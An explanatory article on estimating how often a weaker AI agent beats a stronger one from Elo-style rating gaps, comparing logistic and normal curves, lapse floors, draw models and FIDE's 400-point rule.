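# Estimating how often a weaker AI agent defeats a stronger one from rating models

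## What a rating gap says about the chance of an upset

A rating system uses a record of contests to give each competitor a number, so that the difference between two competitors' numbers predicts how they will fare against each other. The best-known system, Elo, comes from chess. Its formula can also estimate how often a weaker AI agent should beat a clearly stronger one.

The *rating gap* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. The higher-rated player is the *favourite* and the lower-rated one is the *underdog*. An *upset* is a contest that the underdog wins, so a draw does not count. A player can be anything that competes, such as a person, a football team, a chess program or a language model.

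The Elo system is named after Arpad Elo, a physics teacher at Marquette University in Milwaukee and a strong amateur chess player. In 1959 the United States Chess Federation appointed him to lead a committee reviewing its ratings. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) recalled that none of the systems then in use drew on the established theory of measurement, so he built one that did. The American federation has used it since 1960, and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. Elo thought it would work for any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs. FIFA uses it to rank national football teams (Szczecinski, 2026, *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*), and *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) lists uses in tennis and several team sports. The Computer Chess Rating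 Lists website rates chess engines from the games they play against each other. For language models, *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) cites one paper on good practice in Elo rating and another that maintains an Elo table of models for social-science work.

### What the numbers mean

Nobody can measure playing strength directly, so a rating is an estimate based on wins, draws and losses and on who the opponents were.

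Only the gap between two ratings is meaningful. Elo chose an interval scale, like Fahrenheit or Celsius, whose zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list changes none of the predictions. Holý and Černý (2026) start all their players at 1,200 in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* and call the figure arbitrary.

A rating gap is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives the formula the American federation uses to convert the FIDE ratings of players new to its lists. For FIDE ratings up to 2000, it multiplies the rating by 1.5667 and subtracts 1,073. Two players rated 1500 and 2000 by FIDE, 500 points apart, become roughly 1277 and 2060, which is 783 points apart. The gap between two agents' ratings from different leaderboards is therefore unusable until a common set of opponents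 links the two lists.

### The Elo formula

Call the gap D. In the version of Elo now in general use,

underdog's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player's *expected score* is the average number of points they should get per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The two players' expected scores add up to 1. The ratio of the favourite's expected score to the underdog's is 10^(D/400), where D is the rating gap, so a gap of 400 points gives a ratio of 10 to 1. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten.

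| Rating gap D | Odds on the favourite | Underdog's expected score | Games per point for the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 24% | 4.2 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% | 101 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 1,001 |

In a game without draws, the underdog's expected score is the chance of an upset. If draws are possible, the expected score is only an upper bound on that chance. For example, an underdog with an expected score of 9.1% might win one game in eleven, or might never win and draw two in eleven.

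The difference between two Elo ratings is enough to predict a result because of an assumption about odds. The lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) begin with two players' records against the same typical opponent. Suppose the first player beats that opponent 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the second does so 40% of the time, which is odds of 2 to 3. The rule divides the first odds by the second to get 4.5 to 1, so the first player should beat the second about 82% of the time. An Elo rating is in effect the logarithm of a player's odds, rescaled for convenience, and logarithms turn this division into subtraction. The rule sensibly gives equal players a 50% chance each and gives no chance to a player who never beats anyone, but the notes leave open whether other rules would also meet these conditions.

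The figure of 400 comes from chess administration. According to the same notes, the American federation already sorted its members into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a difference of one class to mean a score of about 75% for the stronger player. That score corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, which have a base-10 logarithm of 0.477. Rounding this up to 0.5 makes 200 points worth a factor of 10^0.5 in the odds, and 400 points a factor of 10. Because of the rounding, the underdog gets 24% at a gap of 200 rather than 25%. This explanation is a reconstruction, given half in jest. Elo began with a normal curve, under which upsets become rare faster as the gap widens, and the table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) still gives the underdog 0.08 at 400 points.

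None of this shows that the probabilities are correct. Szczecinski points out that FIDE and FIFA both use the term "expected score" without stating a probability model from which to calculate an expectation. Holý and Černý say outright that the formula is an assumption about how games turn out, though anyone with a record of results can test it.

### How a result moves a rating

After each game the system compares what a player scored with what the formula predicted:

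new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The *K-factor*, K, is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. If a player rated 1600 meets one rated 2000, with K at 20 for both, the underdog's expected score is 0.091. If the underdog wins, their rating rises by 20 × (1 − 0.091), or 18.2 points, to 1618.2, and the favourite's falls by the same amount to 1981.8. The gap shrinks from 400 to about 364, which raises the underdog's expected score in their next game to 0.110. A loss would have lowered the underdog's rating by 20 × 0.091, or 1.8 points, and a draw would have raised it by 8.2.

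At a 400-point gap, one win raises the underdog's rating as much as ten losses lower it. So if the underdog does win one game in eleven, the gains and losses cancel and the gap stays around 400. If it wins more often, the gap shrinks until the predicted win rate matches the actual one.

The choice of K is a compromise because a large K lets a few lucky games distort a rating, while a small K makes the rating lag behind an improving player, as Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games, 20 for most other adults and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. According to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older handbook page, a rating turns over in about 75 games at K = 10. The American federation recalculates K for each event by dividing 800 by the sum of the games the player completes in it and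 an "effective" number of earlier games. A player with 6 effective games who plays 4 more gets a K of 80, and one with 50 who plays 10 more gets 13.3.

Ratings remain noisy whatever the value of K. Elo compared rating players to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a yardstick tied to a swaying rope. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's ranking and found that most national teams' ratings had not yet settled.

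### The steps of an estimate

To estimate how often one agent will upset another, an analyst has to do six things, roughly in this order.

1. Define the event. One upset in one game is a different event from at least one upset in a hundred games. At a gap of 800 points, with no draws and independent games, the first has a chance of 1.0% and the second a chance of 63%. The conditions of play belong in the definition as well: among strong human players, Berg found, having the white pieces and so the first move is worth about 35 rating points.

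2. Choose a curve, meaning a rule that turns a gap into a probability. The Elo formula is one candidate.

3. Fit the ratings to results. The update rule does this game by game, which suits people, whose strength changes. A model whose weights stay fixed does not improve between games, so an analyst can fit all its results at once.

4. Allow for uncertainty in the ratings. The fundamental weakness of Elo's system, according to Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, is that it treats every rating as equally precise; his own Glicko systems attach a margin of error to each. The effect on upsets can be large. If the true gap is as likely to be 200 points as 600, the underdog's expected score averages 13.5%, although the formula gives 9.1% for the midpoint of 400.

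5. Check the predictions against games, preferably games that played no part in the fitting. Among contests where the predicted chance of an upset was about 10%, the underdog should have won about one in ten.

6. Ask whether one number per agent is enough. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of three ratings can reproduce the results.

### Why large gaps are the hard case

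Most recorded contests are between near equals. Tournament organisers and matchmaking software pair players of similar strength, and Berg notes that leading chess players seldom enter open tournaments where they might meet much weaker opponents.

The chess statistician Jeff Sonas had access to virtually every game that FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010, 1.54 million in all. Sonas (2011) reported in *The Elo rating system* that the rating gap was exactly 180 points in 4,642 of those games, exactly 400 in 836 and exactly 700 in 53. The favourites scored 98.1% in the 53 games with a 700-point gap, so the underdogs took one point in total, compared with the 0.9 that the Elo formula predicts. This close agreement is very weak evidence for the formula, because one more underdog win would have doubled the observed rate and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

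Even when pooled, games between players with very different ratings are too few to estimate the chance of an upset precisely. Sonas later told Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, that players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000 in only 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023. The favourites took 192 of the 199 points. If the other seven points were seven wins, the usual 95% interval for the underdogs' chance of winning runs from about 1.4% to 7%. On the Elo curve, those chances correspond to rating gaps of about 740 and 450 points, so fifteen months of such games are too few to distinguish between the two gaps.

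For players rated below 2650, FIDE counts any gap above 400 points as exactly 400 when it updates ratings, so it rarely needs to know how likely an upset is across a larger gap. Games between chess engines provide little of the missing evidence about large gaps. Berg analysed nearly 100,000 games among 88 programs, but their ratings ran from 2,901 to 3,496, so no two were more than 595 points apart.

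Questions about AI agents often concern larger gaps than these, such as how often an old model would beat one several generations newer, or how often a weak model would succeed as the supervisor of a much stronger one. Measuring the upset rate directly at such gaps takes many games. For the underdog to take ten points, the two agents would need to play about 1,000 games at a gap of 800, and about 10,000 at a gap of 1,200. Without that many games, the estimate has to be extrapolated from contests between near equals, and it depends heavily on the shape of the curve in its *tail*, the part at large gaps where upsets are rare.

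## Choosing the curve that turns a gap into a probability

The Elo formula is one of many curves that could turn a rating gap into a chance of winning. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) lists the conditions such a curve must meet when every game has a winner. A player's chance must rise with their rating advantage, from almost 0 at a huge disadvantage to almost 1 at a huge advantage, and the two players' chances must add up to 1. Rating systems mostly use two of the curves that meet these conditions.

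The Elo formula is a *logistic curve*, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Most modern versions of Elo use it, and so does Glicko. Elo originally used the *normal curve*, or Thurstone-Mosteller model, which also underlies TrueSkill, the system that ranks players on Microsoft's Xbox Live. The two curves are nearly the same for players of similar strength but differ greatly for players far apart.

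Either curve can have any scale. FIFA's formula divides the rating gap by 600 and Elo's divides it by 400, according to Szczecinski and Djebbi, so a 600-point FIFA gap means the same 10-to-1 odds as a 400-point Elo gap. An analyst has to convert a gap to the right scale before reading a probability from it.

### Deriving the curves from performance on the day

Both curves follow from a simple model of performance. In each game, a player's performance is a random draw from a distribution located at their rating, and the player with the higher draw wins. We observe the result but not the draws.

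Suppose first that performances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the underdog is rated 1600 and the favourite 2000.

1. The favourite's performance minus the underdog's also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 400 points.
2. The variances of independent draws add up, so the variance of the difference is 200² + 200² = 80,000. Its standard deviation is the square root of that, about 283 points.
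3. The underdog wins if the difference falls below zero, which is 400/283 = 1.41 standard deviations below its mean. A normal distribution has 7.9% of its area there.

For any gap D,

underdog's chance on the normal curve = Φ(−D/283)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean.

The logistic curve comes from the same kind of model, but with a different distribution of performances. The *Gumbel distribution* describes the largest of many random values, such as the highest river level in a year. Its tail of high values is longer than its tail of low ones. Berg derives the Elo formula from Gumbel performances with a scale parameter of 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. Under that model, a player rated 2500 performs between 2229 and 3049 about 95% of the time, so an exceptionally good performance is much further from 2500 than an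 exceptionally bad one.

The derivation is short if performances become waiting times. Write β for the scale parameter.

1. Turn each performance X into a time T = e^(−X/β). A higher performance gives a shorter time, so the player with the shorter time wins.
2. If X has a Gumbel distribution located at a rating R, then T has an exponential distribution with rate e^(R/β). It behaves like the wait for an alarm that is equally likely to go off at any moment, and a higher rating means an alarm with a higher rate.
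3. When two such alarms are running, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its share of their combined rate. The underdog's chance is therefore e^(R₁/β) / (e^(R₁/β) + e^(R₂/β)), where R₁ is the underdog's rating and R₂ the favourite's.
4. Dividing top and bottom by e^(R₁/β) leaves 1 / (1 + e^(D/β)). With β = 400/ln(10), e^(D/β) equals 10^(D/400), which gives the Elo formula.

Hua, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling*, trace the same two routes from performances to curves.

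A derivation of this kind shows where a curve comes from, but it is not evidence that the curve is right. Match results alone do not identify the distribution of performances. Reversing both Gumbel distributions, so that the long tail consists of unusually bad performances instead of unusually good ones, leaves the winning probabilities exactly the same. An upset rate that follows the logistic curve could therefore come from weaker agents that sometimes perform far above their usual level or from stronger agents that sometimes perform far below theirs.

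### Where the two curves part

| Rating gap | Underdog's chance, logistic curve | Underdog's chance, normal curve | Logistic divided by normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 36.0% | 36.2% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1.0 |
| 300 | 15.1% | 14.4% | 1.0 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 1.2 |
| 600 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8 |
| 800 | 0.99% | 0.23% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.020% | 15 |
| 1,200 | 0.10% | 0.0011% | 90 |

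The logistic and normal curves differ by at most 0.2 percentage points for rating gaps of up to 200 points. At 400 points they differ by about one percentage point, which a chess organiser could reasonably ignore. At 1,200 points the logistic curve gives the underdog one win in about 1,000 games, while the normal curve gives one in about 90,000.

The curves diverge because their tails shrink in different ways. On the logistic curve, the underdog's chance at a large gap D decays exponentially. It is close to 10^(−D/400), so every further 400 points divides it by about ten. On the normal curve, the main factor is e^(−(D/400)²). Because the gap is squared, each further 400 points divides the chance by a larger number. The chance falls by a factor of 34 from 400 to 800 points, 212 from 800 to 1,200, and about 1,400 from 1,200 to 1,600.

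The two models differ in how likely an extraordinary performance is. With Gumbel performances, an underdog rated 1,200 points below the favourite can make up the whole deficit alone, because a player performs 1,200 points above their own rating about once in 1,000 games. With normal performances, this is six standard deviations above the player's rating and happens about once in a billion games. The underdog's most likely way to win is then for both players to have rare days in the same game, with the underdog performing about 600 points above their rating and the favourite about 600 below. That combination is still rarer than a single 1,200-point Gumbel performance.

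Other distributions would give different tails. Elo's book also discusses basing ratings on a rectangular distribution, in which a performance is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed band and never outside it. With a standard deviation of 200 points, the band is 693 points wide. The underdog would then win 25.3% of games at a gap of 200 points and 8.9% at 400, much as on the other two curves, but would never win at a gap of more than 693 points.

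The story also assumes that all players' performances have the same spread. Berg calls this restrictive and suggests that highly rated players may vary less than lower-rated ones. Unequal spreads affect the tail most. If the underdog's performances had a standard deviation of 300 points and the favourite's had 200, the standard deviation of the difference would be 361. At a gap of 800 points, the normal model would then give the underdog a 1.3% chance of winning, instead of the 0.23% it gives when both standard deviations are 200. An erratic weak agent could therefore beat a much stronger one several times as often as a steady agent with the same rating.

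### Adding a floor

On both standard curves, the chance of an upset shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. That is unrealistic if the favourite sometimes loses for reasons unrelated to the opponent, such as crashing, running out of time or submitting an illegal move. The chance of an upset then has a *floor*, a level it cannot fall below however large the gap.

A simple way to include a floor is

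underdog's chance = f + (1 − 2f) × (chance given by the curve)

Here f is the chance that the favourite loses through a blunder, regardless of the rating gap, and the formula assumes the same chance for the underdog. The logistic or normal curve gives the favourite's chance of winning in the remaining 1 − 2f of games. Two equal players still have a 50% chance each, and the favourite's overall chance can never exceed 1 − f.

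With f at 1% and the logistic curve, the underdog's chance of winning is 24.5% at a gap of 200 points, 9.9% at 400, 2.0% at 800 and 1.1% at 1,200. The floor makes little difference in a close contest, but it doubles the upset rate at 800 points and accounts for nearly all the upsets at 1,200.

If the two agents lapse at different rates, the formula needs two numbers. Let g be the chance that the favourite loses through a lapse and h the chance that the underdog does. The underdog's chance of winning is then g + (1 − g − h) × (chance given by the curve). At large gaps, only g has much effect on this chance, so an analyst should measure the favourite's own lapse rate rather than an average over all agents.

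A constant floor is reasonable when the lapse loses the game by itself. It is less reasonable for ordinary blunders, because the underdog has to notice and exploit them. A strong chess player who leaves a piece undefended may still beat a beginner. The chance of an upset from blunders therefore keeps falling as the underdog gets weaker, although perhaps more slowly than either curve implies. Some tasks also have a floor because an underdog with no skill can succeed by guessing. For example, a random guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

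Whether the floor belongs in the estimate also depends on which contests count. FIDE doesn't rate forfeited or other unplayed games, but it normally rates any game in which both players have made at least one move. A player who never turns up therefore doesn't affect the upset rate in FIDE's records. Someone estimating how often a deployed AI agent will fail would usually want to count crashes, the equivalent of not turning up, because they are failures too.

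Measuring a small floor takes many games. One method is to have the favourite play an opponent that cannot win through skill, such as a program that moves at random, and count the losses. If the favourite loses none of 300 games, the usual 95% upper limit on its lapse rate is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 games without a loss. Without such a record, a calculated upset rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on assuming that the favourite almost never lapses.

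The few recorded chess games at very large rating gaps don't show whether human players have a floor. Underdogs scored 3.5% of the points in Sonas's 199 games, but this could be due to lapses by grandmasters or to underdogs who were stronger than their ratings.

### How large a gap makes upsets rare

Often the question runs the other way: how much stronger must one agent be for upsets to be as rare as some target? Solving the formulas for D gives

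logistic curve: D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − p)/p)

normal curve: D = 283 × z

logistic curve with a floor: D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − f − p)/(p − f))

where p is the target upset rate and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal distribution exceeds with probability p. The last formula has a solution only if p is greater than f.

| Target upset rate | Gap, logistic curve | Gap, normal curve | Gap, logistic curve with a 1% floor |
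|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 382 | 362 | 398 |
| 2% | 676 | 581 | 795 |
| 1% | 798 | 658 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | 874 | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,600 | 1,052 | none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,206 | none |

The normal curve implies that a fairly small increase in the rating gap can make a favourite extremely reliable. A gap of 658 points brings upsets down to 1%, and another 548 points make them a thousand times rarer. On the logistic curve, the same improvement from 1% takes about 1,200 further points. With a 1% floor, the upset rate gets ever closer to 1% but does not reach it, however large the gap. Near that floor, making the favourite stronger has almost no effect, and only making it lapse less often would help.

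A gap calculated with one curve should never be put into the other. Suppose an agent loses 99 games out of 100. The logistic curve converts this record into a gap of 798 points, and the normal curve converts it into 658. Each curve converts its own gap back into the correct upset rate of 1%. But putting the logistic gap of 798 into the normal curve gives 0.24%, about a quarter of the upset rate in the same games used to calculate the gap.

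Using one curve consistently removes that error, but the extrapolated probability still depends on which curve is used. Suppose a new model beats an older one in 99% of games, and the older one beats a still older one in 99%. Adding the two gaps gives the oldest model a chance of about 1 in 9,800 against the newest on the logistic curve, and about 1 in 610,000 on the normal curve. If the newest model also threw away one game in 200 regardless of its opponent, the oldest model's true chance would be above 1 in 200.

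### Why close contests cannot settle the choice

Statisticians have long regarded the choice between the two curves as unimportant. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) says that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice, citing work from 1967 and 1992, the latter by the statistician Hal Stern. Glickman's guide to chess ratings, as quoted by clp on Stack Exchange, calls the choice moot and says that Stern found virtually no difference between the two distributions for paired comparisons. The University at Buffalo lecture notes describe the mismatch as a fudge that most data scientists allow.

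This view is sound for ranking competitors or predicting ordinary games. Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill by redefining what it means to win*, forecast American football results with a normal curve and call its difference from the logistic curve negligible for their work. They also warn that their ratings become unreliable for very lopsided scores, because a team given a huge points handicap seldom wins. Estimating upsets at a rating gap of 1,200 points raises the same difficulty.

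Close contests provide almost no evidence about which curve is right, because the fitted models are so similar. At a gap of 100 points the curves differ by 0.19 percentage points. Two agents would have to play about 250,000 games to shrink the 95% margin of error on the underdog's win rate to that size. Even then, the analyst would need to know the gap almost exactly, since an error of 1.5 points in the gap changes the predicted win rate by just as much. A 1% floor is nearly as hard to detect. At 200 points it raises the underdog's chance from 24.0% to 24.5%, the same change that a five-point error in the gap would produce.

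More data from close contests therefore makes the ratings more precise, but it doesn't make the chance of an upset across a large rating gap any more certain. A model can predict every matchup among near equals very well and still be wrong by a factor of 90 about how often the best of them would lose to an agent rated 1,200 points lower.

Distinguishing the curves takes far fewer games when the rating gap is large. For two agents 800 points apart playing 1,000 games, the logistic curve predicts about ten upsets, the normal curve about two, and the logistic curve with an added 1% floor about twenty.

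Such a test needs an independent estimate of the gap, because a gap fitted to the same 1,000 games would match the result on any curve. One solution is a ladder of intermediate agents, each of which beats the next one down in about 76% of games. Each step is about 200 points on both curves, so four steps put the top and bottom agents about 800 points apart. Games between those two agents then test the tail of the curve, but they also test whether rating gaps add up. A surprising result could therefore mean either that the curve is wrong or that a single rating per agent is not enough.

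Where nobody has run such games, an analyst has to rely on evidence from other contests. *Deciding who's top*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, says that modern Elo uses the logistic curve because weaker chess players won more often than Elo's normal model predicted. This is a reason to distrust the thin tail of the normal curve, at least for people, but it does not show that the logistic tail is right at 1,200 points or that AI agents behave like human chess players. The logistic curve is a sensible starting point, but an estimate for a large gap should also state the result on the normal curve and with a plausible floor. If the three results differ greatly, their spread reflects what is known better than any single result does.

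### FIDE's table and the 400-point rule

FIDE still uses a version of the normal curve. Its regulations give the expected score only in a table, which converts bands of rating gaps into probabilities rounded to two decimal places. At a gap of 400 points, the table gives the favourite 0.92, while the logistic curve gives 0.909, which rounds to 0.91.

The edges of the table's bands show that it is based on a normal curve. The underdog's figure drops from 0.02 to 0.01 at 620 points and from 0.01 to 0.00 above 735. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 285.7 points reproduces both changes. This standard deviation is 200 × 10/7, where 10/7 approximates the square root of 2. The exact value, 282.8, would put the changes at about 614 and 729 points. On the logistic curve, the underdog's chance would not round to zero until 920 points.

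In an older handbook page, FIDE describes the logistic formula as a "close approximation" to the table, but says it uses the table exactly as printed, without working out a third decimal place. The approximation is close for most games but poor at large rating gaps. At a gap of 736 points, the table gives the underdog zero, the normal curve behind it gives 0.5%, and the logistic formula gives 1.4%. The table's zero comes from rounding and does not mean that upsets never happen.

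These entries have no effect for most players, because FIDE counts any gap above 400 points as exactly 400. As Sonas explained to Friedel, this *400-point rule* keeps every expected score between 8% and 92%. A grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 therefore gained at least 0.8 points for any win, even against a beginner.

*FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, a Chess.com article, lists the successive versions of the rule. Until the end of 2021 the cap applied to every game. From January 2022 to February 2024 a player could benefit from it only once per tournament, in the game with the largest gap. From March 2024 it applied to every game again. Since 1 October 2025 it has not applied to players rated 2650 or above, for whom FIDE uses the full gap.

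FIDE said that the latest change would affect about 70 leading grandmasters and ensure that their ratings reflected results against players of similar strength. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said the aim was to end "farming", or collecting rating points from much weaker opponents. A few weeks earlier, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had gained nine points from eleven wins against players rated as low as 1800. Eleven wins at the minimum of 0.8 points each would bring 8.8.

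Under the new rule, a grandmaster rated 2650 has an expected score of exactly 100% against a player rated 1900. By Sonas's calculation, a win adds nothing to the grandmaster's rating, a draw lowers it by 5 points and a loss lowers it by 10. Soon after the change, Nakamura scored 5.5 out of 6 at a Canadian tournament and lost 3.4 points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). With K at 10, his expected score must have been 5.84. If all six opponents were rated more than 400 points below him, his expected score under the old rule would have been 5.52, and he would have lost 0.2 points.

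FIDE applies the cap to each player separately, so the two expected scores in a game no longer have to add up to 100%. When a player rated 2700 meets one rated 1900, the favourite's expected score is 100% and the underdog's is 8%. FIDE uses these numbers to adjust ratings. Neither the 8% nor the 0% implied by the favourite's score estimates how often the underdog will score. Sonas suggested that a cap at 500 or 600 points, which would give the favourite 96% or 98%, would probably match real results a little better than removing the cap.

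## Separating wins from draws

When a game can end in a draw, both standard curves predict an expected score instead of a chance of winning. Subtracting the points that come from draws gives the chance of an upset:

underdog's chance of winning = expected score − ½ × chance of a draw

An underdog with an expected score of 9.1% that draws 10% of its games wins 4.1% of them, because each draw counts as half a point. The chance of a draw cannot exceed twice the underdog's expected score, because the draws alone would then give it more points than its expected total.

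An expected score is easily mistaken for a win probability. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models from puzzle duels, counts each draw as half a win but describes a 400-point gap as a win probability of about 91% for the higher-rated model. That 91% is an expected score, so it includes half the probability of a draw. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates language models on ten games and also counts a tie as half a win, without a separate parameter for ties. Ratings of this kind predict points, so estimating the upset rate requires a second model for draws.

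### Davidson's model

In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number that sets how common draws are. Szczecinski and Djebbi write his model on the Elo scale and call this number κ (kappa). For a gap of D points, the chances of the three results are in the proportions

underdog wins : draw : favourite wins = 10^(−D/800) : κ : 10^(D/800)

Dividing each term by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. If κ is zero, there are no draws and the formula reduces to the logistic curve. Two equal players draw a share κ/(2 + κ) of their games, so if their draw rate q is known, κ can be set to 2q/(1 − q). About a quarter of English Premier League matches ended in draws over the ten seasons that Szczecinski and Djebbi studied, which makes κ about 0.7.

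Glickman (2025) points out in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* that the odds of a win against a loss in Davidson's model do not depend on how common draws are. A 400-point gap in this model always means ten wins for the favourite to each win for the underdog. With κ at 2, that gap gives the underdog 5.8% wins and 36.5% draws. The underdog's expected score is therefore 24%, which corresponds to a gap of only 200 points on an Elo list that counts draws as half points.

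To combine Davidson's model with an Elo rating, an analyst should therefore find the Davidson gap at which the underdog's chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw equals the Elo expected score, then use the chance of winning at that gap. The table does this for an Elo gap of 400 points, where the underdog's expected score is 9.1%.

| Draw rate between equals | κ | Davidson gap | Chance of a draw | Underdog's chance of winning |
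|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 521 | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 33% | 1 | 630 | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 800 | 16.5% | 0.83% |
| 80% | 8 | 1,248 | 18.1% | 0.06% |

All five underdogs have the same Elo gap, but their chances of an upset differ by a factor of nearly 150.

Elo's update rule corresponds to the fourth row. Szczecinski and Djebbi proved that giving half a point for a draw amounts to fitting Davidson's model with κ at 2. If E is a player's expected score, this model gives them a chance of E² of winning and 2E(1 − E) of drawing, as if each game consisted of two smaller games without draws and a player had to win both. At an Elo gap of 800 points, the underdog's expected score is 1.0%, but their chance of winning is only about 1 in 10,000.

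Elo's hidden model also implies that equal players draw half their games, which Szczecinski (2022), in *G-Elo*, calls unrealistic in most sports. The model did particularly badly when he and Djebbi used it to predict Premier League results. An analyst should therefore measure the draw rate in the game being studied rather than rely on Elo's built-in rate.

Davidson's κ is the same for every pair of players. Glickman looked at 19,453 tournament games between chess players rated within 200 points of each other and found that draws became more common as the players' average rating rose. His extension of Davidson's model lets both κ and White's advantage change with that average. It fitted 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments substantially better than versions that held either one constant.

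### A worked conversion

Berg took a more direct approach. Using a database of about 2.1 million human games, he fitted a regression that predicts draws from the two ratings:

logit Pr(draw) = −1.627 + 0.0006955 × White's rating − 0.004668 × absolute rating gap

The *logit* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each 100-point increase in the rating gap lowers the odds of a draw by about 37%, and each 100-point increase in White's rating raises them by about 7%.

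Suppose a player rated 2400 has White against one rated 2800.

1. The gap is 400 points, so the underdog's expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.09%.
2. The logit of a draw is −1.627 + 1.669 − 1.867 = −1.825. The chance of a draw is 1/(1 + e^1.825), or 13.9%.
3. Half of that is 6.94%, so the underdog's chance of winning is 9.09% − 6.94% = 2.15%.

The underdog should win about one game in 47. Treating the expected score as a win probability would give one in eleven, more than four times that rate.

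This calculation ignores White's advantage. If the underdog has White, adding Berg's 35 points to its rating shrinks the gap to 365 and raises its expected score to 10.9%. The chance of a draw stays at 13.9%, because Berg fitted the regression to the players' unadjusted ratings. Subtracting half the draw rate gives the underdog a 10.90% − 6.94% = 3.96% chance of winning, or about one game in 25. The adjustment adds less than two percentage points to the expected score but nearly doubles the upset rate, because the upset rate is a small difference between two larger numbers. Small errors in the draw rate matter just as much for the same reason.

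With the colours reversed, the method gives a negative probability. The underdog now has Black, so the effective gap is 435 points and the expected score is 7.6%. The regression estimates a 17.6% chance of a draw. Subtracting half of that, 8.8%, from the expected score gives the underdog a −1.2% chance of winning.

The likely cause is that the regression uses White's rating to measure how strong the game is, so giving White to the 2800 player raises the predicted draw rate. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a post on the chess site Lichess, found the opposite pattern in recent games between players rated above 2500. When a player rated 2600 has White against one rated 2500, they draw about 45% of their games, compared with 60% between two players rated 2600. When the stronger player has Black, the draw rate hardly falls until the rating gap passes 100 points. Berg also found that human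 underdogs score somewhat more than the Elo formula predicts, which may explain part of the mismatch.

One way to avoid impossible answers is to model wins and losses separately and treat the remaining games as draws. Milvang (2024) did this in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, using 7.67 million games that FIDE rated between 2016 and 2023. In his model, a player wins by outperforming the opponent by more than a certain margin, which is larger for Black, and all other games are draws. For the same two players, his program gives the underdog a 3.1% chance of winning with White and 1.8% with Black. He considers the model good for average ratings of 1600 to 2400 and fairly good up to 2600, so this pair is at the edge of its range. Based on both methods, a fair estimate of the underdog's chance of winning with White is 2% to 4%.

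An estimate for a single game should state who moves first. In chess, White's advantage varies with the players. Milvang found that it grew from 19 rating points at an average rating of 1800 to 36 at 2400, and Berg found 39 points among chess engines. The first move can matter far more in other games. In Four in a Row on the standard board, the first player can force a win, so an otherwise weak agent that has learned the winning strategy can beat any opponent when it moves first.

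If the agents take turns going first, most of the effect cancels out of the expected score. In the worked case, the underdog's expected score averages 9.2% over the two colours, almost exactly what the plain formula gives. For this reason, Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler can swap two models' seats and replay the same random starting conditions.

### Games that strong players draw

In Berg's data, equally rated human players between 2000 and 2900 draw 35% to 55% of their games, and equally rated engines above 2900 draw 46% to 84%. The draw rate rises with rating in both groups. Two equally rated engines that draw 84% of their games each win only 8%.

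Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and may usually consult engines. Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of games between top correspondence players are draws. He designed a new rating system for the International Correspondence Chess Federation because elite players drew almost every game, and under the old Elo-based system those draws barely changed their ratings.

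His best-fitting model gave a draw rate of 42% between two players rated 1500 and 95% between two rated 2500. But it also rated many strong players above 3000, which the federation's officials thought members would not accept. The version in use since 2023 assumes draw rates of 60% and 80%. These figures are a compromise, so they are not a reliable basis for predicting draws between top players.

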